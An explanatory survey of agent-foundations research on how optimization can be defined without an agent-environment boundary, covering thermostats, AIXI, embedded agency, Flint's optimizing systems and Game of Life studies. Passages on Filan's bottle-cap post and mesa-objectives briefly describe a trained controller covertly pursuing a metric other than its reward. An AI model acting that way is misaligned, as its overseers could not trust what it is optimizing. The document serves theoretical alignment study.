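# Agent boundaries and why definitions of optimization do without them

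## Agents, environments and the line between them

An agent, in artificial intelligence and decision theory, is something that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. This description assumes a boundary between an inside, where choices happen, and an outside that responds, with channels that carry observations in and actions out. Some researchers define optimization, roughly the steering of the world into a small range of states, without such a boundary, even though it seems to be what agents do. They ask only whether a whole physical system tends towards a particular outcome. Since 2008 there has been a small literature on how the two descriptions fit together, mostly in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is.

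Suppose a thermostat in a room is set to 20 degrees. An observer can test whether the temperature reliably ends up near 20 by chilling the room, overheating it or opening a window, then waiting and reading a thermometer. The readings would be the same whether the mechanism sat in a box on the wall or ran all through the plaster. It is harder to determine which thing brings the temperature to 20. Candidates include the metal strip that bends with heat, the strip together with its switch, the strip, switch and boiler together, and the person who set the dial. Thermometer readings can't distinguish between these, so someone has to specify where the thermostat ends.

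The same problem arises with the AI agents that companies now deploy, which typically consist of a language model, tools, memory and a program that runs them. *Dalek* (2026), which proposes a different construction, argues that the word "agent" has no fixed referent in such a system. Someone who deploys the same model and prompt twice decides whether that makes one agent or two. Nobody can check a claim that "the agent modifies itself" without first deciding what "itself" includes.

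### The room as one system

The configuration space of a system is the set of all states it could be in. How much detail a state records is a choice. For the room, it might be the position of every atom or just the temperature. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tends to prefer the atomic description. One of Flint's examples is a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on a side, with a single tree in it. Nearly all the possible arrangements of the atoms in the cube are a uniform haze of gas, a minute fraction contain soil, and a still smaller fraction contain a living tree. For a computer that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, Flint likewise includes the physical state of the machine. The numbers being searched don't change on their own, so a space made only of them would leave out the machine that changes them.

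A dynamical system is one whose next state depends on its present state under fixed rules. A toy version of the room has one number, the temperature, and one rule. If the temperature is below 20, it rises by half a degree over the next minute; otherwise it falls by a quarter of a degree. A room that starts at 14 degrees reaches 20 in twelve minutes and then cycles through 19.75, 20.25 and 20. A room that starts at 26 takes twenty-four minutes to reach 20 and then enters the same cycle. If an open window lowers the temperature to 17, it returns to 20 in six minutes. From any starting temperature, the room ends up within half a degree of 20.

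The rule doesn't mention a thermostat. The words "if the temperature is below 20" replace any description of the hardware that makes a cold room warm up. Flint uses the term "optimizing system" for a whole system that behaves like this, moving from a broad set of states into a small target region despite disturbance.

Definitions of optimization still need one boundary, because someone must decide what belongs to the whole system. The toy room is not closed, since heat leaks out and fuel comes in. Flint, who wants physically closed systems, suggests assuming an outside power source and analysing the rest on that condition. But this boundary surrounds everything of interest and does not separate an agent from its environment.

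### The loop, and an agent outside the world

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, separates the agent from its environment at the outset. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration, describes the standard model, called the agent-environment loop, as a two-player game in which the two take turns. At each step the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. The environment's state is generally hidden from the agent, so the agent has only the record of actions and percepts to work from. The thermostat, for example, receives a temperature reading and sends out "on" or "off".

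The notation reflects the separation between agent and environment. Formally, an environment is a function that gives the probability of a sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. Careful authors write it $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, with a double bar instead of the single bar of ordinary conditional probability. The double bar means that the actions $a$ are inputs from outside the environment, so the function assigns probabilities only to the percepts $e$. *AIXIjs* calls the model implicitly dualistic and adds that a real agent would be inside its environment.

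AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the clearest case of an agent that sits wholly outside. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits its rule for choosing actions into one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight $W$ to every sequence of percepts $e$, up to the last cycle $m$, that might answer a sequence of actions $a$:

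$$W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that serves as a guess about the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. A program counts only if it produces the percepts in question when given the actions. AIXI learns because programs that contradict experience drop out as the record grows. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count most.

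The second step picks the action for the present cycle, $k$, with $r$ for the reward that each percept contains:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\,W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The sum in brackets adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima represent the planning steps of averaging over what the environment might send back and choosing the best action, repeated until the last cycle.

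In AIXI, the agent is separate from its environment. In the expression $U(q,\,a_{1:m})$, the program $q$ represents the environment, and the agent's actions $a_{1:m}$ are a separate argument. AIXI also cannot be one of its own hypotheses about the environment, because each hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues note that it therefore cannot consider itself part of the environment.

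Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from body. AIXI's actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it chooses those actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" in a narrower engineering sense, for the split between a language model and the software around it.

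For actual games the picture is a good one. Hutter reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. Those are worlds whose designers had already fixed the buttons and the screen. Hutter also imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, and there the cut looks odder. Camera and microphone supply the observations, motors and a loudspeaker carry out the actions, and the reward depends partly on the battery level. So the battery belongs to the environment, although in any real robot the brain would run on it. (Hutter does describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but only in the loose sense that it interacts with one.)

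### Agents made of the same stuff

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) base their objection in *Embedded Agency* on this contrast, which they illustrate with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and interacts with it only through the screen and controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because the game cannot affect it. He can treat the game as a function and look for the input that gives the best output. Emmy has no such function, because she is part of the world she is trying to change, and the action she takes is one more fact about that world.

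"Embedded Agency" accepts that a model can be instructive even if nobody could run it. It objects to AIXI because the agent-environment loop assumes that an agent has well-defined input and output channels and is made of different kinds of parts from its environment. Neither is true of agents like Emmy. A thermostat illustrates the problem. Its metal strip obeys the same physical laws as the curtain rail, and it can register heat only because it is in the room, at the room's temperature. Enough heat will also warp the strip, after which "20" on the dial may mean 21.

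Another difficulty is that a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it. Suppose two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether one robot decides for both depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself", which physics does not settle.

Removing the boundary between agent and environment also creates a mathematical problem. In the agent-environment loop, actions have no probabilities, so an agent can evaluate any of them. When the agent is part of the world, its action is an event with a probability, like any other. Suppose it has to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note and, because it knows its own program, is certain that it will take the ten. To work out what would happen if it took the five, it would divide the probability of taking the five and getting a particular result by the probability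 of taking the five. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. An outside observer avoids this problem only by having already divided the universe, when posing the choice, into an agent and a remainder with a gap where the agent fits, a step that Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work".

Several theorists have since tried to put an AIXI-like agent inside its world. The direct way is to let one set of hypotheses explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed that version and proved that for some sequences of actions it fails to learn even the simplest environment, one that returns each action as a percept. An adversary picks the actions in that proof, and it is not known whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the same failure. A variant with rescaled probabilities does learn deterministic environments.

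*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving agents beliefs about whole "universes" that contain the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. An agent that meets its exact copy can then treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and cooperate where a classical agent would defect. This is one way to solve the puzzle of the two robots without redrawing the boundary around either. But even though the agent is now part of the world it models, the record of events is still divided into percepts and actions.

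One can also drop the channels. Wyeth and Hutter describe a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring whose most extreme version treats the agent as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful.

A grid is the easiest place to see what boundaries a world supplies before anyone assumes channels. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study worlds in which one fixed local rule governs every location. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite board of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The next state of any finite patch of cells depends only on the patch and the ring of cells around it, and that ring is the patch's boundary. Predicting two steps ahead requires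 a ring two cells wide.

This works for every patch, including empty ones, so nothing in the grid singles out one boundary over another. To get an agent, Lewandowski and colleagues also have to require that the patch work as an automaton, with an internal state, an input area and an output area. They then prove that if the input area coincides with the boundary of the internal state, the arrangement is equivalent to the ordinary loop, in which an agent acts on a partly hidden environment. The loop can therefore be recovered from a world without built-in agents, once someone has specified which cells to look at.

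### Optimizing system, optimizer, agent

Writers on these questions often conflate optimizing systems with optimizers. An optimizing system is the whole, such as a thermostat, boiler, air and walls that together tend towards 20 degrees. An optimizer is a part of the system to which the optimization is attributed. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations group Dovetail, states that using the word "optimizer" requires the system's states to have some notion of location, in which case it may be possible to attribute the optimization to a particular region. Flint argues that some systems, including a growing tree, have no such region.

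Authors differ on what more a system needs to count as an agent. Flint treats agents with goals as a subset of optimizing systems that includes a ball-moving robot but not the tree. Authors also disagree on whether a thermostat qualifies. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as the classic simple agent, because a sensor and a switch connect it to the world. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that deliberate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for agency, because it uses its set temperature only for comparison with the current one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in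 pursuit of it. They observe that one could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. All of these authors could still agree on how the room's temperature will change.

How much of optimization can a theory explain by looking only at whole systems, and when does an account of agents have to draw a line between agent and environment within the system? Some attempts to answer define optimization without an agent. Others propose formal candidates for the boundary, namely Cartesian frames, Markov blankets (sets of variables that screen off an inside from an outside), and the boundaries of the alignment researcher Andrew Critch. Still others examine cases in which moving the line changes which thing is the agent.

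## Defining optimization without an agent, 2008 to 2020

The definition that later writers set out to improve on begins with an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores an outcome by how unlikely it would have been if nobody had steered towards it. The score needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent likes them, and a way of measuring how many outcomes there are. For a finite set, counting will do. One counts the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one that happened, compares that number with the total, and takes a logarithm:

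$$\text{optimization power}(x)=\log_2\frac{|S|}{|\{s\in S : s\succeq x\}|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible outcomes, $x$ is the one that happened, and $s\succeq x$ means that the agent likes $s$ at least as much as $x$. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half as large.

A row of eight lamps, each on or off, has 256 possible outcomes. If someone wants as many lit as possible and seven end up lit, nine outcomes are at least as good: the eight ways of lighting seven lamps, and the full row. The score is $\log_2(256/9)$, or about 4.8 bits. The full row would score 8 bits. If the person instead wanted as few lit as possible, 255 of the 256 outcomes would be at least as good as seven lit, and the score would fall below 0.01 bits. The score therefore depends on what the person wants as well as on which lamps are lit.

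Yudkowsky recognised that an observer can't see a preference ordering. Any string of thirty coin flips could be exactly what some mind wanted. He proposed attributing wants to a system only when doing so shortens the total description of the observations, including the description of the wants. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description that gives the coin a goal. Describing a system as optimizing becomes worthwhile when people who disturb it lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is close to the test Flint proposed twelve years later, except that Yudkowsky's version depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind could predict a human brain mechanically, without mentioning its goals.

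*Order-theoretic optimization* also uses an ordering, but places it directly on the states of a system without assuming a mind. A preference is then only one way to interpret the ordering. But some ordering ranks any given outcome first, so any outcome can get the maximum score if the ordering is chosen freely. *Defining optimization*, an agent foundations group's account of the open problem, lists this among the difficult cases. The group doesn't consider it a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

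### A bottle cap and a liver

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) wanted a better definition of optimization for a practical reason. A programmer might train a controller, a neural network that turns observations into actions, by selecting for high reward. Without the programmer's knowledge, the controller might itself search for actions that score well on a different metric, one that has tracked the reward so far but may not keep doing so. Filan wanted to detect this from the source code before anyone ran the program.

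Filan criticizes a family of definitions, including Yudkowsky's, that say a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. Applying such a definition requires a boundary from the start, because one has to know what to remove to imagine the world without the system.

The first counterexample, which Filan credits largely to Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can answer that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. Filan dislikes that answer because a system that is suboptimal in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if its source code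 makes it easy to predict.

The second counterexample is Filan's own liver. If it failed, Filan would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make Filan's bank balance much higher. The definition therefore counts the liver as an optimizer of Filan's income, even though it actually breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

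Readers suggested several ways to fix the definition. One was to call the bottle cap and the liver products of an optimizer (a designer, or evolution) rather than optimizers. Filan replied that this would still link the liver to an optimizer of income, and would make the Earth's crust the product of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader wanted to require sensing, a choice of behaviours and a connection between them, which amounts to defining an agent again. A third imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. Both it and an ordinary cap keep the water in under ordinary conditions, but the intelligent one would do so in a far wider range of circumstances, including when people tried to remove it.

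Filan (2024), in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, later found cases where the comparison test fails in the opposite direction. They are modelled on thought experiments in moral philosophy in which someone does something by choice, although a hidden backup would have made it happen anyway. A thermostat with a spare that starts only when the first one breaks has the same structure. If the first one is removed, the room still reaches 20 degrees, so by that test the first thermostat optimizes nothing, even though it is running the boiler.

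Filan hoped for a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, just as anyone can recognise an algorithm as gradient ascent by seeing that each iteration improves on the last. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no such definition.

### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers the system as a whole rather than its parts. An optimizing system tends towards a small target region despite perturbations, and Flint calls the larger set of states from which it does so the basin of attraction. Flint's test is whether the system still heads for the target after being disturbed, unlike Yudkowsky's, which measures how improbable the final state is.

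The main example is a program that computes the square root of two by searching for the $x$ that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$. It starts with a guess of 1.0, then repeatedly calculates the slope, $4x(x^2-2)$, and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. If someone uses a debugger to change the guess to 3 halfway through, the slope there is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most code doesn't recover from changes like this. If someone overwrites a web server's variables in the middle of a request, the server will probably crash or return nonsense.

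Each clause of the definition applies to this program. The configuration space is the set of physical states of the whole computer. The target region is the set of states in which the memory holds the square root of two, or the nearest number the machine can store. For other systems, the region has many members. For example, a ball in a valley with several dips may come to rest in any of them, and a disturbance may change which one.

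Flint describes the program's basin of attraction as every number the machine can store as a guess, but with the settings in Flint's code the basin is smaller. Any positive guess up to about 15.8 leads to the square root of two. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, a guess of exactly 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 23 sends the estimates further and further away. This fits Flint's more general remark that every basin has an edge. Flint says that a system "dies" when it leaves its basin, and that an existential catastrophe is life on Earth leaving its basin.

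The perturbation clause requires only that a system recover when pushed along some dimensions. The program, for example, recovers from changes to the guess but not from changes to most of the computer's other memory.

Billiard balls in motion have no such dimension, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because, if something nudges it, it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. The bottle cap fails because its basin is no larger than its target. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but nothing brings back a molecule placed outside.

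### The thermostat in numbers

The thermostat passes, and a smoother rule than the earlier one makes this easy to check. Suppose that each step halves the distance to 20 degrees:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\tfrac12(20-T_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |T_n-20|=\frac{|T_0-20|}{2^n}$$

Let the basin be the temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, and the target region those within half a degree of 20. The table shows rooms that start at the two extremes, 0 and 40 degrees, and a room that was at 20 degrees until an open window cooled it to 12.

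| Step | From 0 | From 40 | After a drop to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 19 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 21.25 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 20.63 | 19.75 |
| 6 | 19.69 | 20.31 | 19.88 |

The room takes six steps to come within half a degree of 20 from either extreme, and no more than six from any temperature in between. After the drop to 12, it returns to this target region in four steps. The region is one fortieth as wide as the basin, and once the temperature is inside, it stays there. This description satisfies every clause of the definition without mentioning an agent, a sensor or a preference for 20 degrees.

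By the same calculation, a cup of tea cooling in a room at 20 degrees is also an optimizing system, judged by temperature alone. It follows roughly the same rule as the thermostat, with its difference from room temperature halving perhaps every twenty minutes, and so does a glass of iced water as it warms up.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint accepts such cases and separates them by degree, using three measures. One is robustness, which is how many dimensions a system can be disturbed along, and how far, without changing where it ends up. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom if someone moves it, but a fence across the slope will stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom and which can lift it over the fence. The larger system is more robust, and Flint sees a continuous gradient between the two systems rather than a sharp boundary. The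 tea and the thermostat differ in the same way. If the window stays open on a freezing day, the tea cools with the air, while a thermostat with a strong enough boiler keeps the room near 20°C.

Duality is the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. It copes with changes to the vase and the furniture, but a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it. This suggests that one could find the optimizer experimentally by looking for the part where small damage stops the optimization. A reader objected that a well-built AI would survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk and still be the thing doing the optimizing. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

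A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can give the robot a new destination for the vase. No tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

The thermostat is easy to retarget by turning the dial or tampering with the sensor. If the sensor reads three degrees low, the room settles at 23 instead of 20. Swapping the boiler for a weaker one usually just makes the room warm up more slowly. One of Flint's readers noticed that small changes redirect a system when they come before the point of decision but not after it. Experiments on a whole system can therefore reveal some of its internal structure, although the definition does not require it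 to have any.

### Which part does the optimizing?

Flint uses the tree as evidence that an optimizing system may contain no agent. In the sealed cube described earlier, the basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, from a seed upwards, and the target region contains those in which the tree has reached its maximum size. The tree recovers from losing leaves and branches, and can even regrow from the stump if someone cuts through the trunk.

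Flint considers two candidates for the part that does the optimizing. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but nobody can point to a region of the cube that contains it, and it doesn't drive the growth of this one tree. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout and small changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, and no copy does anything without the cell's machinery and the water, energy and nutrients that the rest of the tree collects. Flint concludes that the tree does not divide into an engine and an object of optimization.

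Flint treats the liver the same way. A person trying to make money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system that overcomes many obstacles on the way to a high bank balance, and the liver is necessary for that. Flint compares asking whether the liver is "the" optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. Such questions generally have no answer, and Flint recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer and asking only about the overall system.

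Filan rejected this reading of the example in the discussion under Flint's essay, replying that a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it performs its tasks reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable. Filan denied only that it optimizes income. That is a question about which goal to assign to a part, and Flint's proposal removes it instead of answering it. This is a loss for a programmer who wants to know whether a trained controller has its own goal, because everyone already agrees that the controller, the computer and the training process together reach high reward.

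Another commenter doubted that the tree example settles anything about agency. A tree seems to respond to information: its branches grow towards light, its roots grow towards water, and it drops its leaves when the season changes. A system might lack a separate part that does the optimizing and still be an agent as a whole.

### Choosing a system and drawing a line inside it

Flint's definition does not require separating an agent from the rest of the system, but someone must still choose the system, the variables that describe it, and the region that counts as small. Each of these choices can change whether the system qualifies as optimizing.

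The satellite example shows how much the choice of system matters. Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, though a later passage of *The ground of optimization* uses one to illustrate a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. One reader pointed out that real satellites in low orbits lose speed to the thin upper atmosphere. If the system includes this drag and the target is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite heads there from many orbits, and any thrusters that hold it up are a perturbation. If the system instead includes the thrusters and the target is the original orbit, the satellite returns to that orbit when drag perturbs it. The motion is the same in both descriptions, but the analyst has moved the drag and the thrusters between "system" and "disturbance".

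Physics makes the choice of variables unavoidable. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible, so two different complete states of a closed system never become the same state. If a state recorded everything, a broad basin of states could not converge on a smaller target. A room that starts at 0 degrees and one that starts at 40 can end up alike only because "temperature" leaves out the fuel burnt and the heat that went through the walls. In 2008, Yudkowsky had described an optimizer as forcing the variables it cares about into order and moving the disorder into those it doesn't care about, such as waste heat. Flint's definition includes no agent that cares about particular variables, so the analyst has to choose them.

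Flint discusses entropy to address a different worry, that every sealed system eventually runs down. The outside power source mentioned earlier or a time limit resolves that worry, but the analyst still has to decide whether to describe the room by its temperature or by the position of every atom.

These choices are less contentious than deciding where an agent's boundary lies, since people who disagree about where the thermostat ends can still agree on the table of temperatures. But the definition gives them no reason to measure temperature rather than the amount of dust in the air.

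### Attractors, time and size

Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states towards which the system evolves from a wide range of starting points. A review that appears with *The ground of optimization* presses the point. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system will by definition still reach the target, so the clause about perturbations adds nothing. Flint had also wondered whether the mathematics covers systems that settle along some dimensions and not others, and the reviewer replies that this is standard. (The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning.)

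The redundancy charge seems logically right, but the clause is still a useful reminder to check that the basin contains the states that real disturbances would produce. The definition's lack of novelty matters less than the systems it admits by counting attractors as optimizers. A reader asked whether a black hole in the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for a larger black hole. Flint said yes, as with a ball rolling downhill, and added that the definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency. *Defining optimization* similarly treats attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and reserves the more interesting class for agents. The same group still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case and reports that the field has no accepted formal definition.

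Another objection is that the definition needs time. Mathematicians can state the problem "find the $x$ that makes this smallest" without mentioning before and after, and some programs solve it in one go. To minimize $(x^2-2)^2$, such a program would solve $4x(x^2-2)=0$ by algebra and pick out the square root of two. This looks like optimization, but the program never moves from worse answers to better ones. Flint asked why dependence on time should count against the definition, but agreed that the one-shot solver is a fascinating case.

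We can bring time back by looking at the computer instead of the mathematics, since the machine passes through a series of states on its way to the answer. But the program handles perturbations badly. If someone changes the 2 to a 3 halfway through the algebra, no later step will correct it. Flint's definition picks out processes that correct their errors, and some methods of finding the best answer do not correct errors.

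The hardest objection concerns how to measure size, since the target has to be small compared with the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises this problem for infinite spaces. A square-root algorithm may take any positive number to a short interval around the answer, but that interval contains as many points as the whole positive line. Comparing lengths works better than counting points, but any finite interval is a vanishing fraction of an infinite line, so an algorithm that lands within a millionth of the answer scores no better than one that lands within a thousand.

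The problem also arises in finite spaces. One reader gives the example of a program that keeps setting a variable to 0. If the variable has 8 bits, the target is one state out of 256. With 64 bits it is one out of about 18 billion billion, though the task is no harder. In the thermostat example, the target is one fortieth of the basin, or 5.3 bits on a logarithmic scale. If the basin ran from −20 to 60, the figure would be 6.3 bits, even though the room and boiler were the same. Yudkowsky's measure has the same weakness, and an early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem space. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, makes the dependence explicit with a default distribution over outcomes, such as the one expected if nobody acts. Even with a default, extreme cases give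 odd results. Hitting the exact best point of a continuous range scores infinitely many bits, as a commenter on *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) pointed out.

In reply, Flint measured the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the basin. A rock that stays in a box then scores zero, because its target and basin are the same set. The universe tends towards disorder, but disordered states make up nearly all possible states, so Flint called it at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Several readers wanted to replace the target region with a ranking of states, which would also cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final destination. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, since some ranking fits whatever a system does. During the exchange, Flint came to think that a version with rankings might be possible, given a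 measure of how tightly a system's evolution is constrained. Flint had no such measure and asked the readers for one.

### The definition on a grid

Conway's Game of Life removes some of these difficulties. The system is the whole board and the rule is exact. Different boards can also turn into the same board, so a basin can lead to a smaller target. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) matches Flint's examples with well-known patterns. A block, four live cells in a square that never changes, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, corresponds to the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its path. An eater destroys gliders that hit it and then returns to its original shape. Like the ball in the valley, it counts as an optimizing system, and its target is a board empty except for the eater.

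The study then defines robustness exactly. Take a pattern $p$, a set $C$ of surroundings in which it might find itself, and a set $P$ of target boards. Write $c(p)$ for the board that results from placing $p$ in surroundings $c$, and $s^n$ for $n$ steps of the rule. The pattern is robust for $P$ within $C$ if

$$\text{for every } c\in C \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } s^n(c(p))\in P$$

An eater is robust in this sense within the set of boards that contain only gliders heading towards it. Every disturbance is already on the board at the start, such as a glider that will hit the pattern twenty steps later, so no one has to intervene from outside. The larger $C$ is and the smaller $P$ is, the more the pattern resembles an optimizing system. The study considers several measures of size, including the number of boards in a set, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest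 program that describes the set, but does not settle on one.

A pattern is retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for different targets. A glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, can be turned to fire into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer can produce a new output when given a new input. The second example suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because if a small change to the input redirects the pattern, surroundings that happen to make that change will redirect it too.

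A correction to the study withdrew one of its examples of an optimizing system, the empty board. An early version had included it because a few stray cells on the board soon die out, but they die out just as readily in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would also qualify. A commenter compared this with two planets on course to collide twenty light years from Earth. The universe as a whole tends robustly towards that collision whatever people on Earth do, so a description of the whole can be correct but irrelevant to the part people care about.

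The Game of Life has no built-in division between agent and environment, so the study had to add one. The expression $c(p)$ depends on a "mask", which marks the cells where the pattern replaces whatever the surroundings contained. By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells plus a margin one cell wide. It is used only to set up the board, before the rule starts running. Without it, the board has a single fixed future, and one cannot ask what the same pattern would have done in other surroundings.

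## Why an account of agents needs an inside and an outside

The Game of Life study needed its mask to examine what the same pattern would have done on a different board. Several alignment researchers think something similar is needed whenever someone asks about an agent as well as an outcome. Many of them argued this in replies to Flint, whose definition of optimization they mostly liked.

### Whose goal it is

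When training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, alignment researchers call that goal a mesa-objective. Filan's worry about a controller that has learned to seek the wrong thing concerns mesa-objectives. In a 2021 discussion under a post by Demski, one participant proposed a way to define them. An experimenter would put the trained system into every possible environment and record what it does in each. If the system always acts optimally, and every environment has the same finite sets of states and actions, these records determine the reward function it pursues, up to a change of scale and zero point.

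Observing a thermostat in one environment is not enough to identify its goal. Suppose the weather never changes and the boiler burns for half of every hour. The thermostat might be keeping the room at 20 degrees or keeping the boiler on half the time. A cold snap would distinguish these goals, because keeping the room at 20 degrees would require the boiler to burn for longer, while keeping the boiler on half the time would let the room cool.

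Another participant objected that agents and environments exist only in people's descriptions of the world. Nobody can separate "your atoms" from the surrounding ones and put them in other surroundings, because they are entangled with everything else. The first participant agreed that any line between agent and environment is arbitrary, but replied that without one the question "the mesa-objective of what?" has no answer. Anyone who defines a mesa-objective is already describing the world, so drawing a line in that description adds no new problem. This seems right, but it shows only that the question presupposes a line, not that the line exists outside our descriptions.

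The discussion also gave a reason to rely on the boundary between agent and environment as little as possible. Game theory assumes that each player can already tell which things are the other players, but a real AI system would have to work that out. Strategies that lead to cooperation without identifying any agents might therefore be more robust. The boundary causes less trouble during training, since the developer controls both the system and its environment.

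A reader of *The ground of optimization* saw the same presupposition in how Flint treats disturbances. Flicking the switch that turns off an AI is a tiny physical change, yet it ends the optimization. The reader argued that you can't measure the size of a disturbance in any interesting way unless you already know which part of the system does the optimizing. If so, Flint's measure of robustness requires identifying the optimizer, which Flint wanted to avoid.

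### Moving the agent somewhere else

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked that Flint's definition doesn't force anyone to separate agent from environment. In the discussion under Flint's essay, Shah used it to define an object that can be separated from its environment. A task is an environment together with a target region, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. The object's performance is how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands disturbance. Its generality depends on how many different tasks it can solve and how well. Artificial general intelligence is then a program at least as general as a human.

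What counts as the object being added depends on what the environment already contains. Suppose the target for an unheated room on a cold day is a temperature within half a degree of 20. Adding a metal strip and a switch achieves this only if the room already has a boiler for the switch to turn on. Otherwise, the added object has to include the boiler as well.

Shah noted that the definition covers accounting software, because the software and an accountant together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. One possible fix was to require that the system also withstand changes in what the human does. Another commenter imagined a large model trained on real-world data and a second program that gives it tasks and queries it. Neither would solve the tasks alone, and Shah confirmed that the definition applied to the two together.

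Flint noticed a different difficulty. A robot that can put a vase anywhere has to be told where. Strictly speaking, writing new coordinates into its memory makes it a different object, so no single object solves all the tasks. Flint suggested a function that takes a goal and returns an object, so that the robot's general design would stay the same across tasks.

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that an agent's performance will generally not survive a change of context, which can include other agents, language and technology as well as physical surroundings. They therefore attribute intelligence to the agent and its context together. Mateusz Bagiński explores a parallel in biology in *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026). Genes and viruses reproduce only by using machinery that is not their own, and Bagiński asks how well this idea carries over to agents. A thermostat can't warm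 a room without a boiler, much as a virus can't reproduce without a cell.

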